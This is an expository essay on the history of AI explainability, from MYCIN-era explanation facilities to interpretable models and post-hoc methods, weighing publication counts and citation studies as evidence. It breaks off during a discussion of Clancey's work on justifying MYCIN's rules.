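# Why AI explainability moved from explanation facilities to interpretable models

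## Explanation facilities, interpretable models and the claim that one replaced the other

Explainability in artificial intelligence is about how people can learn why a system reached a particular conclusion. In the 1970s and 1980s the problem arose mostly with expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying knowledge people have written down. Their builders often added a separate part, the explanation facility, which answered users' questions about the system's advice. Much of today's AI instead uses learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. Researchers who want to understand such a model tend to speak of making the model itself understandable or of analysing it after training. Since about 2016 their field has usually been called XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence.

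The claim that explanation went from being a facility attached to the system to being a property of the model combines several changes into one, and different authors use some of its words to mean different things.

### Readable rules and fitted numbers

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which decides which rules to try and applies those whose conditions hold. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, includes a rule from MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory staining test) and round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 measures how strongly the conclusion would hold if the conditions were definitely true. A physician can read this rule and object to it.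 The program can also keep an inference trace, a record of which rules it tried and which succeeded. When a user asks how the program reached a conclusion, the explanation facility uses the trace to find the rules that produced it and prints them in English.

Developers train a learned model instead of writing its rules. In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning most common in practical decision-making, a developer supplies examples paired with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the outputs fit the answers well. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". The guidelines contrast such systems with those that use rules and facts "encoded by human experts", such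 as early medical expert systems.

The spam filter's parameters determine its decisions, but no one chose them to mean anything to a reader. There can also be a great many of them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a neural network that classifies images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations for a single image. Those operations can be traced, but a person checking one per second would need more than three hundred years to get through them.

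A model can be a "black box" even when nothing about it is secret. As Mihály Héder points out, every bit of a machine-generated model is open to inspection, but we still lack an understanding of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a function that its owner keeps proprietary. Publishing the formula removes the secrecy but does not make a complicated function comprehensible.

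Models learned from data can also be readable. Rudin's example is a three-rule list that predicts re-arrest from age and number of past crimes. It looks like a rule of thumb that someone made up, but an algorithm found it in the data. Expert systems, meanwhile, can grow until nobody can follow them. The usual contrast between readable rules and unreadable networks is therefore only a tendency.

### What "interpretable" means

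Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning" and that papers claimed it for their models without argument. He responded by distinguishing transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. Post-hoc methods may use a sentence of text, a picture or a similar past case, for instance, without necessarily showing how the model works. Much of the later literature has adopted this distinction.

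Transparency, in turn, can apply to a whole model, its parts or its training procedure. A model is *simulatable* if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. Training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, provably converges on a single solution, but this cannot be proved for deep networks in general.

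A model can be easy to understand in one respect and hard in another. A linear model may have one weight per input and still mislead, because the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. A decision tree with fifteen levels of yes-or-no tests can have 32,768 leaves, far too many to hold in mind, yet any single prediction takes only fifteen tests. Similarly, an expert system often has a large rule base but a fairly short trace for any one case. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. That seems right, and it means that judging whether a model is interpretable requires examining the particular model, not only its type.

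Here, *interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. It is *intrinsic* when it comes from the form of the model, as in a short rule list. Intrinsic interpretability covers Lipton's simulatability and decomposability. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. *Explainability* is the broad term for any means of making a system's conclusions understandable, in expert systems as well as learned models.

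Many authors define these terms differently. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, largely reserve "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretability" for understanding that designers build in, though they acknowledge that some studies use the terms interchangeably. For Gilpin and colleagues, an explainable model must be interpretable and also complete, meaning that its explanation accurately describes how the system operates, so not every interpretable model is explainable. ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses both words in the title of its technical specification on the subject. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, mention a British parliamentary committee that heard witnesses use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability",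 sometimes interchangeably, and chose "intelligibility" instead.

Preece and colleagues note that when the old issue of explainability returned with deep learning, "interpretability" had become the more common word for it. Rudin adds that many earlier papers on interpretable models have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title. Anyone who tracks the field by keyword could therefore mistake a change of vocabulary for a change of practice, or miss decades of work published under other names.

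### Local, justified, faithful

A *local* explanation, such as the rules behind one patient's diagnosis, accounts for a single decision and perhaps for decisions on very similar inputs. A *global* explanation, such as a printout of the entire rule base, describes how the model behaves overall. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known post-hoc methods, explain individual predictions by identifying the inputs that counted most. Reading a local explanation as a global one can be misleading. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes local approximations as accurate only for a "slice" of the model, and for some image explanations that slice is very small. In the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map of which regions mattered.

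A *justification*, by contrast, explains why a rule or conclusion is sound, and it depends on facts about the world as well as facts about the program. MYCIN's trace could show that the *Neisseria* rule had fired, but not why round gram-negative organisms should suggest *Neisseria*. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the MYCIN project's retrospective, calls the missing material "support knowledge", the links that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules are compressed forms of underlying models of disease, and that one can support them only by going back to those models.

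Learned models have the same gap in a different form. Suppose the only orange objects in a set of training pictures are basketballs. A classifier may then label every orange object a basketball, and an observer who traced that behaviour exactly would have a correct account of the model and no good reason to believe its next answer. (To complicate things, Biran and Cotton used "justification" in 2017 for what Lipton calls post-hoc explanation, as *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) records. Here the word keeps its older sense.)

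*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually computed. It is easy to confuse with agreement between outputs. Let *f* be a trained model and *g* a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate *f*. One can measure how often *g*(*x*) equals *f*(*x*), over all inputs for a global surrogate or over inputs near one case for a local one. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) call this kind of imitation fidelity in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*. But *g* can agree with *f* on every input and still compute its outputs differently. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a surrogate that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well, and it would then give a defendant a reason that the original model did not use.

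Rudin goes further, arguing that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that was faithful throughout would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This argument works well against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but less well against a partial description, which can leave out a great deal without misstating anything. Gilpin and colleagues see a trade-off: a list of every operation in a network is complete but useless to a person, while a one-line summary is easy to grasp but predicts little. They say a good method should let people move between the two.

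### Three questions in one claim

The claim that interpretable models replaced explanation facilities can be divided into three questions. Which kind of system do people want explained, an expert system or a learned model? Does the effort go into a separate component or into the model itself? And is the explanation for end users, who act on the system's advice, or for developers, who build and debug it?

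The three answers need not change together. If a hospital replaces an expert system with a neural network and buys a tool that prints reasons beside each prediction, the kind of system changes, but the explanations still come from a separate component and the audience stays the same. When a lender fits a short rule list to its repayment records and gives the list to its loan officers, the effort also shifts to the model itself, but the readers are still end users. All three answers would change only if the readers were engineers looking for bugs.

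The question of whether explanation is a separate component causes the most confusion, because in post-hoc methods it still is. Rudin writes that in recent work "a second (posthoc) model is created to explain the first". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also describes systems in which one model chooses and another, trained separately, puts the choice into words. This structure is close to Scott and colleagues' diagram of an expert system, in which a rule interpreter, a set of rules and a data base are "augmented by an explanation capability". "From facility to model" is therefore a fair description of intrinsic interpretability but a poor one of post-hoc explanation, which keeps the separate facility and attaches it to a different kind of system.

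MYCIN's explanation facility read the same rules that the inference engine applied, along with the record of the run, whereas some post-hoc methods only feed inputs to a model and observe the outputs. The facility also relied heavily on the system's intrinsic interpretability. Scott and colleagues explain that MYCIN's rules used a library of just 60 basic elements, so a general routine could translate them into English. Other expert-system explainers were more separate from the systems they explained. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Rex, an independent program that built a "story" of how an expert system got from data to conclusion.

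Some modern research does not fit neatly under either component or model. Certain methods look inside a trained network to find out what its parts represent, which Gilpin and colleagues compare to explaining the internal data structures of a program. These methods are separate from the model but aim to understand its own workings. Preece and colleagues class methods that draw on a network's inner states as transparency-based, though they note that Lipton counts the visualisations as post-hoc. Under the usage adopted above, such work is post-hoc because it starts from a finished model, but anyone who claims that effort has moved "into the model" may well mean this work.

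Developers were part of the audience for explanations from the beginning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists debugging as a reason for wanting explanations, along with educating and persuading users. Preece and colleagues divide the modern audience into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and observe that the first three groups write nearly all of the literature while users generally write none of it. A large literature is therefore weak evidence that users are getting explanations.

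### What each kind of evidence could show

Counts of published papers can show which systems researchers tried to explain, and for whom, if the count includes all the alternatives. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) included only explanations of specific decisions for end users. It can therefore show changes in the systems behind those explanations, but it omits work that went into models or served developers.

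The designs of particular systems are the most direct evidence on the question of components. A description of a system's architecture shows which part produces the explanations and what it draws on, and designers often give their reasons. But the well-described systems are the ones somebody thought worth writing up, so they are a poor guide to how common any approach was.

Tests of faithfulness can suggest a motive for a shift but cannot date it. If post-hoc explanations often misdescribe the model, that is a reason to build models people can read, whether or not anyone acted on it. Experiments with users also bear on motive. They can show whether an explanation or a readable model helps people make better decisions or catch the system's errors, or only makes them more confident. The results therefore help show whether it would matter to end users if researchers turned their attention elsewhere.

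Funding calls, statutes and company documents are dated, so they help establish the order of events. They record what people with money or authority asked for, which systems the requests covered, and on whose behalf they were made. Finding out what engineers built in response requires examining the systems themselves.

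## Counts of published research, and what Nunes and Jannach's review shows

Most counts of research on explainability start in the 2010s and so leave out expert systems almost entirely. Nunes and Jannach went back to the 1980s, collecting papers on explanations in "advice-giving systems", their term for expert systems, other knowledge-based systems, decision support systems and recommender systems. Their figures are good evidence that researchers turned from explaining rule-based systems to explaining other kinds of system, but poor evidence that they turned from building explanation facilities to building interpretable models, because the selection rules excluded most papers on such models.

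### How they chose the papers

Researchers doing a systematic review fix their search terms and selection rules in advance, which makes it harder to pick only the papers that suit them. On 12 August 2016 Nunes and Jannach searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Springer Link. A paper had to contain "explanation", "justification" or "argumentation" and name a kind of system or task, such as "expert system", "decision support system", "decision making" or "recommender". They searched abstracts in the first three libraries and keywords in Springer Link, and found 1,209 papers after removing duplicates.

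Screening titles and abstracts left 386 of these, and reading the full papers left 302. The exclusion rules then removed another 85, including 57 that mentioned explanations without describing them. Of the remaining 217 papers, 101 proposed a technique for generating explanations, 89 described a tool with an explanation facility, 22 evaluated explanations and five discussed foundations. One researcher judged each paper and consulted a second about borderline cases. Other readers might have judged some papers differently, but Nunes and Jannach put their analysis of each paper online, where anyone can check it.

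### From rules to a mixture of methods

Nunes and Jannach recorded how each system in the 190 technique and tool papers arrived at its advice. Some systems combined methods, so there are 208 entries. An asterisk in the table below marks rows calculated from their published figures.

| Nunes and Jannach's counts | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010 to August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based methods | 28 | 33 | 11 | 7 |
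| Other knowledge-based methods* | 5 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| Everything else* | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| All method entries* | 35 | 69 | 43 | 61 |
| Technique and tool papers* | 32 | 62 | 40 | 56 |
| Tool papers alone* | 17 | 39 | 18 | 15 |

Rule-based methods fell from 80 per cent of all method entries in the 1980s to 48, 26 and then 11 per cent in the three periods that followed, while machine learning rose from 6 per cent to 19, 28 and 39 per cent. These percentages are also calculated.

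Knowledge-based methods of all kinds still outnumber machine learning in the last period, 31 to 24, so learned models did not simply replace rule-based systems. Without the rule-based systems, each group has 24 entries. Of the 24 remaining knowledge-based entries, eight are systems that reason with formal logic and five are systems that weigh options against several criteria.

Recommender systems probably explain much of the rise in machine learning. Nunes and Jannach divide their machine learning entries into three groups. Collaborative filtering, which recommends items that similar users liked, has no entries before 2000 and five in each period since. Hybrid methods have one entry in the 2000s and eight in the 2010s. The remaining group, "feature-based" methods, has 2, 13, 6 and 11 entries in successive periods. These methods made up 19 per cent of all entries in the 1990s and 18 per cent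 in the 2010s, so they did not contribute to the growth in machine learning's share between those decades.

The table reflects changes in both what people wanted advice about and how systems produced it. Health was the most common field among the tool papers, largely because of the medical expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers most often evaluated explanations of recommendations for films, music and other media. The search terms contributed to this pattern because they included "recommender" but not "classifier" or "neural network".

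The last column covers only about six and a half years, so its totals look too small. Technique and tool papers fell from 6.2 a year in the 1990s to 4.0 in the 2000s, then rose to 8.6 in the 2010s. Work on explaining rule-based systems had shrunk a great deal by 2000 but then held steady, at about 1.1 entries a year in both the 2000s and the 2010s.

Tool papers come closest to a count of explanation facilities, because a paper qualified as one only if it presented software that included a facility. Their share of technique and tool papers rose from 53 per cent in the 1980s to 63 per cent in the 1990s, then fell to 45 per cent in the 2000s and 27 per cent in the 2010s. But Nunes and Jannach suggest that researchers may once have been more willing to treat a description of a working system as a contribution in itself. If so, developers could have kept building explanation facilities without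 publishing papers about them. The number of tool papers per year also fell from 3.9 in the 1990s to 1.8 in the 2000s, but then rose to 2.3 in the 2010s. The technique papers, which outnumbered tool papers in the 2000s and 2010s, also proposed ways of generating explanations for users.

### How often researchers tested the explanations

None of the 32 technique and tool papers from the 1980s evaluates its explanations beyond toy examples. The figure rises to 8 of 62 in the 1990s, 12 of 40 in the 2000s and 20 of 56 in the 2010s. The total is 40 of 190, which Nunes and Jannach give as 21.1 per cent in a table and 21.5 per cent in their text. Most of the evaluations are in technique papers, including about half of those published from 2000 onwards, while only five of the 89 tool papers have one.

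Just over half of these evaluations were user studies, so researchers tested their explanations on people in only about one in nine technique and tool papers. That figure excludes the 22 evaluation papers, all of which report user studies. Nunes and Jannach attribute some of the early neglect of evaluation to lower methodological standards, but they find it surprising that almost two thirds of the papers from the 2010s still lack one.

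These rates suggest that researchers did not give up rule-based explanation because users did badly with it. If they had, the literature should contain the disappointing experiments. The technique and tool papers of the 1980s contain no such experiments, and those of the 1990s contain only eight evaluations of any kind. Criticism of the early facilities probably influenced designers, but it can rarely have rested on published tests of the system being criticized. When researchers did run user studies, mostly later, the results conflicted.

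### When interest in explanation declined

Accounts of the field differ on when interest in explanation faded. Confalonieri and colleagues write that it subsided along with interest in expert systems after the mid-1980s. But Nunes and Jannach's counts peak in the 1990s, when technique and tool papers nearly doubled from the 1980s and even rule-based entries increased. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, describe explanation as an important topic in both the 1980s and the 1990s.

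The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the sources don't all describe the same thing. Confalonieri and colleagues give one sentence of history and no count. One of the two works they cite for it is the 1992 paper on Rex, a new kind of explanation system, so inventive work was still going on. Mueller and colleagues say that little new research appeared during the winter, but they add that some researchers applied the earlier methods to new problems. Nunes and Jannach counted those applications too. Of their 62 technique and tool papers from the 1990s, 39 described tools. These figures fit well with a pattern in which people keep building systems with an established method for years after new ideas about it have become scarce.

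Counts by decade also hide when in the decade papers appeared. If many expert-system papers had been published between 1990 and 1993 and few afterward, Nunes and Jannach's table would still show a high count for the 1990s, and Mueller and colleagues would still be right about when the winter began. Nunes and Jannach also point out that computer scientists published more papers of every kind as time went on. A doubling in the number of papers on explanation need not mean that a larger share of researchers cared about it.

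The most plausible reading is that new ideas about explaining expert systems became scarcer around 1990, applications continued through much of the decade, and the low point came in the 2000s. Nunes and Jannach suggest that this low point came because knowledge-based systems were in decline and the people building recommender systems with machine learning were more concerned with making the right recommendation than with explaining it.

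The number of technique and tool papers fell by about a third from the 1990s to the 2000s, but research continued. Mueller and colleagues, who include William Clancey, one of the researchers behind MYCIN's explanations, list a good deal of work from the period on explaining systems that reason with probabilities, systems that reason from similar past cases, software agents and tutoring programs. They also plot the publications in their bibliography by year. However, they call the bibliography selective, and they added nearly 200 references to it between the 2018 and 2019 versions, so the plot supports the claim that there was a trough but not a precise estimate of its depth.

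The recovery is less disputed. Nunes and Jannach saw a considerable increase in published research in the years just before their search. Mueller and colleagues date a new generation of systems from the mid-2010s, and *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) gives 2016 as the year research re-emerged. All three link the revival to machine learning.

### Work that the review left out

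Nunes and Jannach wanted to help people design explanation facilities, so they covered only explanations given to end users about specific decisions. They excluded visualisations that help data scientists understand an algorithm's output, and methods for turning a neural network into rules unless the authors described how users would receive those rules as explanations. Their search terms did not include "interpretability" or "interpretable". At the end of the paper, they say that explanations for data scientists, "what is generally referred to as explainable artificial intelligence", are outside its scope.

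Nunes and Jannach's review might well have left out a paper on the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest that Rudin holds up as a readable model. Its authors would probably have called the list "interpretable" and reported its accuracy. The search would have missed the paper unless the abstract also contained "explanation", "justification" or "argumentation". Even if the search had found it, Nunes and Jannach might well have rejected it, since the list describes a whole model and the authors might not have discussed how to explain a particular prediction to a defendant or a judge.

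Suppose that half of all explanation researchers had switched to designing readable models in 2005. Most of their new papers would have been ineligible, so the review would have included fewer papers from then on. The same drop would have occurred if those researchers had lost interest in explanation and taken up robotics, and we couldn't tell from the decade counts which had happened.

The machine learning entries in the table suggest that explanation facilities continued even as the kind of system changed. Each entry represents a paper in which a system using a learned model also gave its users an explanation.

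Leaving out developers matters just as much. According to Mueller and colleagues, large numbers of deep learning papers have tried to visualise, compare and understand networks for other researchers. Few of those papers could have met Nunes and Jannach's rules. The search also came too early to include SHAP, which dates from 2017, and most of the boom in post-hoc methods.

### The case for more separate explanations

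Nunes and Jannach argue that researchers should look for ways to generate explanations that are "as independent as possible" of the process that produced the advice. They do not recommend putting explanation into the model.

Nunes and Jannach found that most explanations were closely tied to how the system reached its advice. If a system used rules, its explanation was often a translation of the rules that had fired, and many authors said little more about how they generated it. Only 11 studies described an approach that would work regardless of the system's method. One group, for example, explained recommendations using tags that people had attached to the items.

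The main attraction of an independent explanation method is that developers could reuse it with many kinds of system, including those with complicated or confidential algorithms. Nunes and Jannach also believe that users gain more from learning why an option suits them than from a trace of the system's reasoning. A shopper choosing a camera may want to know that it is light and has a long battery life, but not how the shop's software ranked it.

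The drawback is that such an explanation may have nothing to do with the system's actual reasons. The camera may have come first because the shop earns more from it. Nunes and Jannach accept that independence "compromises system transparency", and they doubt that such explanations are appropriate when a system makes decisions about individuals on its own. They also mention an approach much closer to intrinsic interpretability, in which the developer chooses a learning algorithm designed to yield explainable recommendations. But they give it only one sentence and hope that explanation will move further from the model, which matters to anyone citing their review as evidence that it moved into the model.

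### Counting "explainable" and "interpretable"

A simpler way to look for a shift is to count how often researchers use each term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for several exact phrases. They found "explainable artificial intelligence" in one publication each in 2004, 2005 and 2006, two in 2017, 22 in 2018 and 1,963 in 2024. They found "interpretable artificial intelligence" in only 64 publications in 2024, so the "explainable" phrase seems to be about 31 times as common.

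The lead of "explainable" over "interpretable" depends on the noun that follows. "Interpretable machine learning" rose from four works in 2014 to 960 in 2024, and "explainable artificial intelligence" leads that phrase by only about two to one. People who write about interpretability evidently prefer the term "machine learning". Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" in the search for "interpretable" multiplies the count by 15, a larger effect than most trends anyone would use such counts to measure.

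The early figures are just as misleading. By 2018, Nunes and Jannach had found 217 papers on explanation going back to the 1980s, but a reader who dated the field by its present name would conclude that it barely existed before that year.

The terms don't separate the methods either. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define interpretable AI as AI that is transparent by design, yet they classify mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained neural network has learned, as a post-hoc approach. "Interpretability" therefore covers both models that people can read and methods for analyzing models they can't. Searches also badly undercount work on mechanistic interpretability. The Web of Science listed 23 publications on the term for 2024, but many researchers in the field publish on blogs and forums, which the database does not index.

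Other researchers do not distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability". *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports 7,767 publications pairing "machine learning" with "interpretability" in Scopus, another large database, between 2014 and 2025. The survey presents this count as a sign of momentum in "explainable ML research".

The words that appear with "explain" are more informative. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) compared the proceedings of conferences on machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and cognitive science. Cognitive scientists used words for explanation far more often, and they wrote about participants, tasks and effects, while researchers in the other fields wrote mostly about models and data. This fits the idea that machine learning researchers think of explanation as something to do with the model,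 but it is weak support because the method was a plain text match. An author who "explains" a formula to the reader is counted, and machine learning papers mention models whatever their topic.

*Multiplex coupling* (2026) gives another reason to distrust keywords. It took 3,628 journal articles from 2015 to 2025 with "XAI" or one of its longer forms in the title, and compared the works they cited with their keywords. Two articles that cited the same works were hardly more likely to share keywords than two picked at random. Terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning" occur throughout the field, while different groups draw on different literatures. Citations are better evidence of whether one body of work grew out of another.

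### Who cites whom

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, used citations to map research on explainable systems. They began with 104 papers that they already considered formative and 261 from a Scopus search for words such as "interpretable", "black box" and "explainable". After discarding irrelevant papers, they had 289 core papers and gathered 12,412 papers that cited them. Their map places two core papers close together if many later papers cite both.

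Research on explaining expert systems is closely connected to later work on recommender systems, intelligent agents and devices that sense their surroundings. Abdul and colleagues found that recent work on interpretable machine learning is poorly connected to the expert-system literature and has developed mostly on its own. Older methods for explaining classifiers, from the mid-2000s, were closer to the expert-system literature than to this recent work. Abdul and colleagues suggest that the older methods may be obsolete, that the newer researchers may be working on different problems, or that they may have neglected past work.

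The map looks more like the work of two communities than of a single one that changed its mind, as the phrase "from facilities to models" suggests. One community kept its links to the expert-system tradition and went on studying users, while the other grew out of machine learning and seldom drew on that earlier work. The topics of their papers differ in the same way, with the first group heavily emphasizing tests with real users and the second mostly validating its methods on commonly available datasets.

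Abdul and colleagues put rule lists and other "glass box" models in the same broad community as methods that build a proxy to explain a black box, so their map can show that machine learning researchers formed a separate literature, but not how much of it was about interpretable models. They also chose the core papers partly on their own expertise, and revisited the selection when topics they expected were missing.

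A much smaller survey by Miller and colleagues supports the same conclusion about users. They examined 22 articles from the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which included suggestions from people in the field, and judged 17 to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no social science research on how people explain things, and only one built its algorithm on such research. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, four used data from studies of human behaviour. Miller and colleagues argue from the survey that AI researchers were mostly building explanations for themselves, though they call it "merely illustrative", which is fair for so few papers.

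*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers a far larger collection of 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. The search terms included "explainability", "interpretability", and phrases such as "feature importance" and "saliency". Jacovi also added papers from hand-made reading lists and followed citations to find more. The number of papers grew quickly, with especially large spurts outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Because the collection mixes the two vocabularies, it cannot show whether one became more common relative to the other. It also favours papers whose authors describe their work as XAI, a term that Jacovi notes is much newer than the research.

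Jacovi's citation figures are more useful here. They include the ten computer science papers that XAI papers in computer science cite most. Eight of the ten present post-hoc methods, with the papers on LIME and SHAP at the top. The other two discuss what explanation is and how to study it, so none of the ten introduces an intrinsically interpretable model. Researchers cite LIME and SHAP for many reasons, including to criticise them, so the list doesn't show that they approve of these methods. But if the field had put most of its effort into building interpretable models by 2022, one would expect at least one such model to be on the list.

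### Papers that claim to study interpretable models

Only one of these counts directly separates interpretable models from post-hoc explanations, and its result seems to contradict Jacovi's list. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers from six recent meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. It searched abstracts for both "explainable" and "interpretable" and their related nouns, so the choice of word matters less than in other counts. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the work claimed in each paper.

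On average across the six meetings, 50 per cent of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and 25 per cent claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models. The first figure was between 47 and 56 per cent at every meeting. Taken at face value, these figures are the best evidence in any of the counts that machine learning researchers now put more effort into building interpretable models than into explaining black-box models afterwards.

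The breakdown by topic makes the figure harder to accept. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31 per cent of the papers were about concept-based explanations, a group that includes sparse autoencoders, which split the internal activity of a trained network into parts that people may be able to name. Another 19 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability and 18 per cent about feature attribution, the family that includes LIME and SHAP. In their introduction, Moshkovitz and colleagues class all three as post-hoc. The numbers do not strictly contradict each other, because the topics overlap and developers can build concepts into a model from the start. Still, the language model may well have labelled some papers "interpretable by construction" when the researchers were examining a finished network.

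The accuracy check is too small to settle this. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the language model on 88 per cent of them. Because there were 20 different questions, each was checked little more than once on average, and the one about interpretable models may not have been checked. They also stress that the language model recorded what authors claimed, not whether the claims were true. Lipton's complaint that authors call their models interpretable without argument therefore applies to this count.

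Practitioners seem to rely on separate methods regardless of what conference papers study. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods, and 70.6 per cent reported using feature attribution. More than half said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. The sample is small. The questions were also about explainability methods, so people who had just used a readable model may not have thought they had anything to report.

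In 56 per cent of the conference papers, the authors claimed to have checked whether explanations were faithful to the model, but they claimed to have run a user study in only 11 per cent. The user-study share is about the same as the one in nine calculated from the older technique and tool papers in Nunes and Jannach's review, even though those papers were all about explanations for end users.

There is no comparable figure for any earlier period. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a few recent years, while Nunes and Jannach cover the earlier decades but excluded the papers needed for a comparison. Until someone classifies those older papers in the same way, a share of 50 per cent could be a rise, a fall or no change.

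## How expert systems produced explanations, and why their designers changed approach

By 1981, long before learned models dominated the field, at least one designer of expert systems had made explanation part of building the system instead of leaving it to a separate component. Within about a decade, others were arguing for separating explanation from the system's construction. Both approaches were reactions to MYCIN's explanation facility.

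### Up and down the chain of rules

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe gave the program a command, RULE, that displayed the rule it was trying, in the programming language LISP. The team realised that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, let users repeat it to see more of the reasoning, and added a second command, HOW.

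Both commands depend on *backward chaining*. The program starts from a question it has to answer, called a goal, and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. Each condition in those rules becomes a goal in turn. When the program needs a fact that no rule can supply, it asks the user.

Suppose a lender has a system with two rules:

- **Rule 1:** If the applicant's income is low and the applicant has missed a payment, then the risk is high.
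- **Rule 2:** If the applicant's income is under 20,000, then the income is low.

The goal is to determine whether the risk is high. Rule 1 is the only rule about risk, and its first condition is that the income is low. Rule 2 can determine whether it is, but it needs the amount, which no rule supplies. The program therefore prompts the user for the applicant's income.

If the user types WHY instead of a number, the facility moves one step up the chain and prints Rule 2, with the explanation that the amount will help determine whether the income is low. If the user types WHY again, the facility moves up another step and prints Rule 1, with the explanation that the income result is needed to determine whether the risk is high.

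The user then enters 18,000. Rule 2 succeeds, the program asks about missed payments, the user answers yes, and the program concludes from Rule 1 that the risk is high. The user can now use HOW to trace the reasoning behind this conclusion. The facility replies that it used Rule 1, because the income is low and the applicant has missed a payment. If the user asks how it established that the income is low, it cites Rule 2 and the figure of 18,000. If the user asks where that figure came from, there are no more rules to cite. In such cases, MYCIN replied "You said so", followed by the number of the question.

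These answers came from MYCIN's inference trace, which its designers called a history tree. Scott and colleagues write that the tree also recorded why any rule had failed, so MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When one user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it answered that the only relevant rule required a round organism, and this one was rod-shaped.

The method was easy to reuse because any program that chains backward through rules can keep such a record. Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert system shells (ready-made packages for building such systems) adopted it.

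### What the trace left out

A rejected applicant might ask why the limit is 20,000 and not 15,000. HOW can only show Rule 2, which states the limit but gives no reason for it.

William Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, in a program called GUIDON. He had expected to reuse the explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article on the epistemology of MYCIN's rules, describes what was missing.

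His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule mentions neither fact, and MYCIN could apply it without them. But a physician who knows the reason for the rule can also tell when to break it, for instance when the infection might kill the child.

Adding a sentence of justification to every rule would not have solved the problem. Some of MYCIN's rules identify an organism by its laboratory properties, and others rest on definitions or everyday facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Clancey thought it reasonable to explain these by stating what kind of rule they were. Causal rules need more explanation, and there is no obvious place to stop, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. Physicians also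 often could not justify the rules they believed and followed, so the missing reasons were not always steps that an expert had consciously taken and a programmer had left out.

Clancey responded by connecting each rule to something the reader already understood. He describes a program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection, but the reader had to infer the remaining steps.

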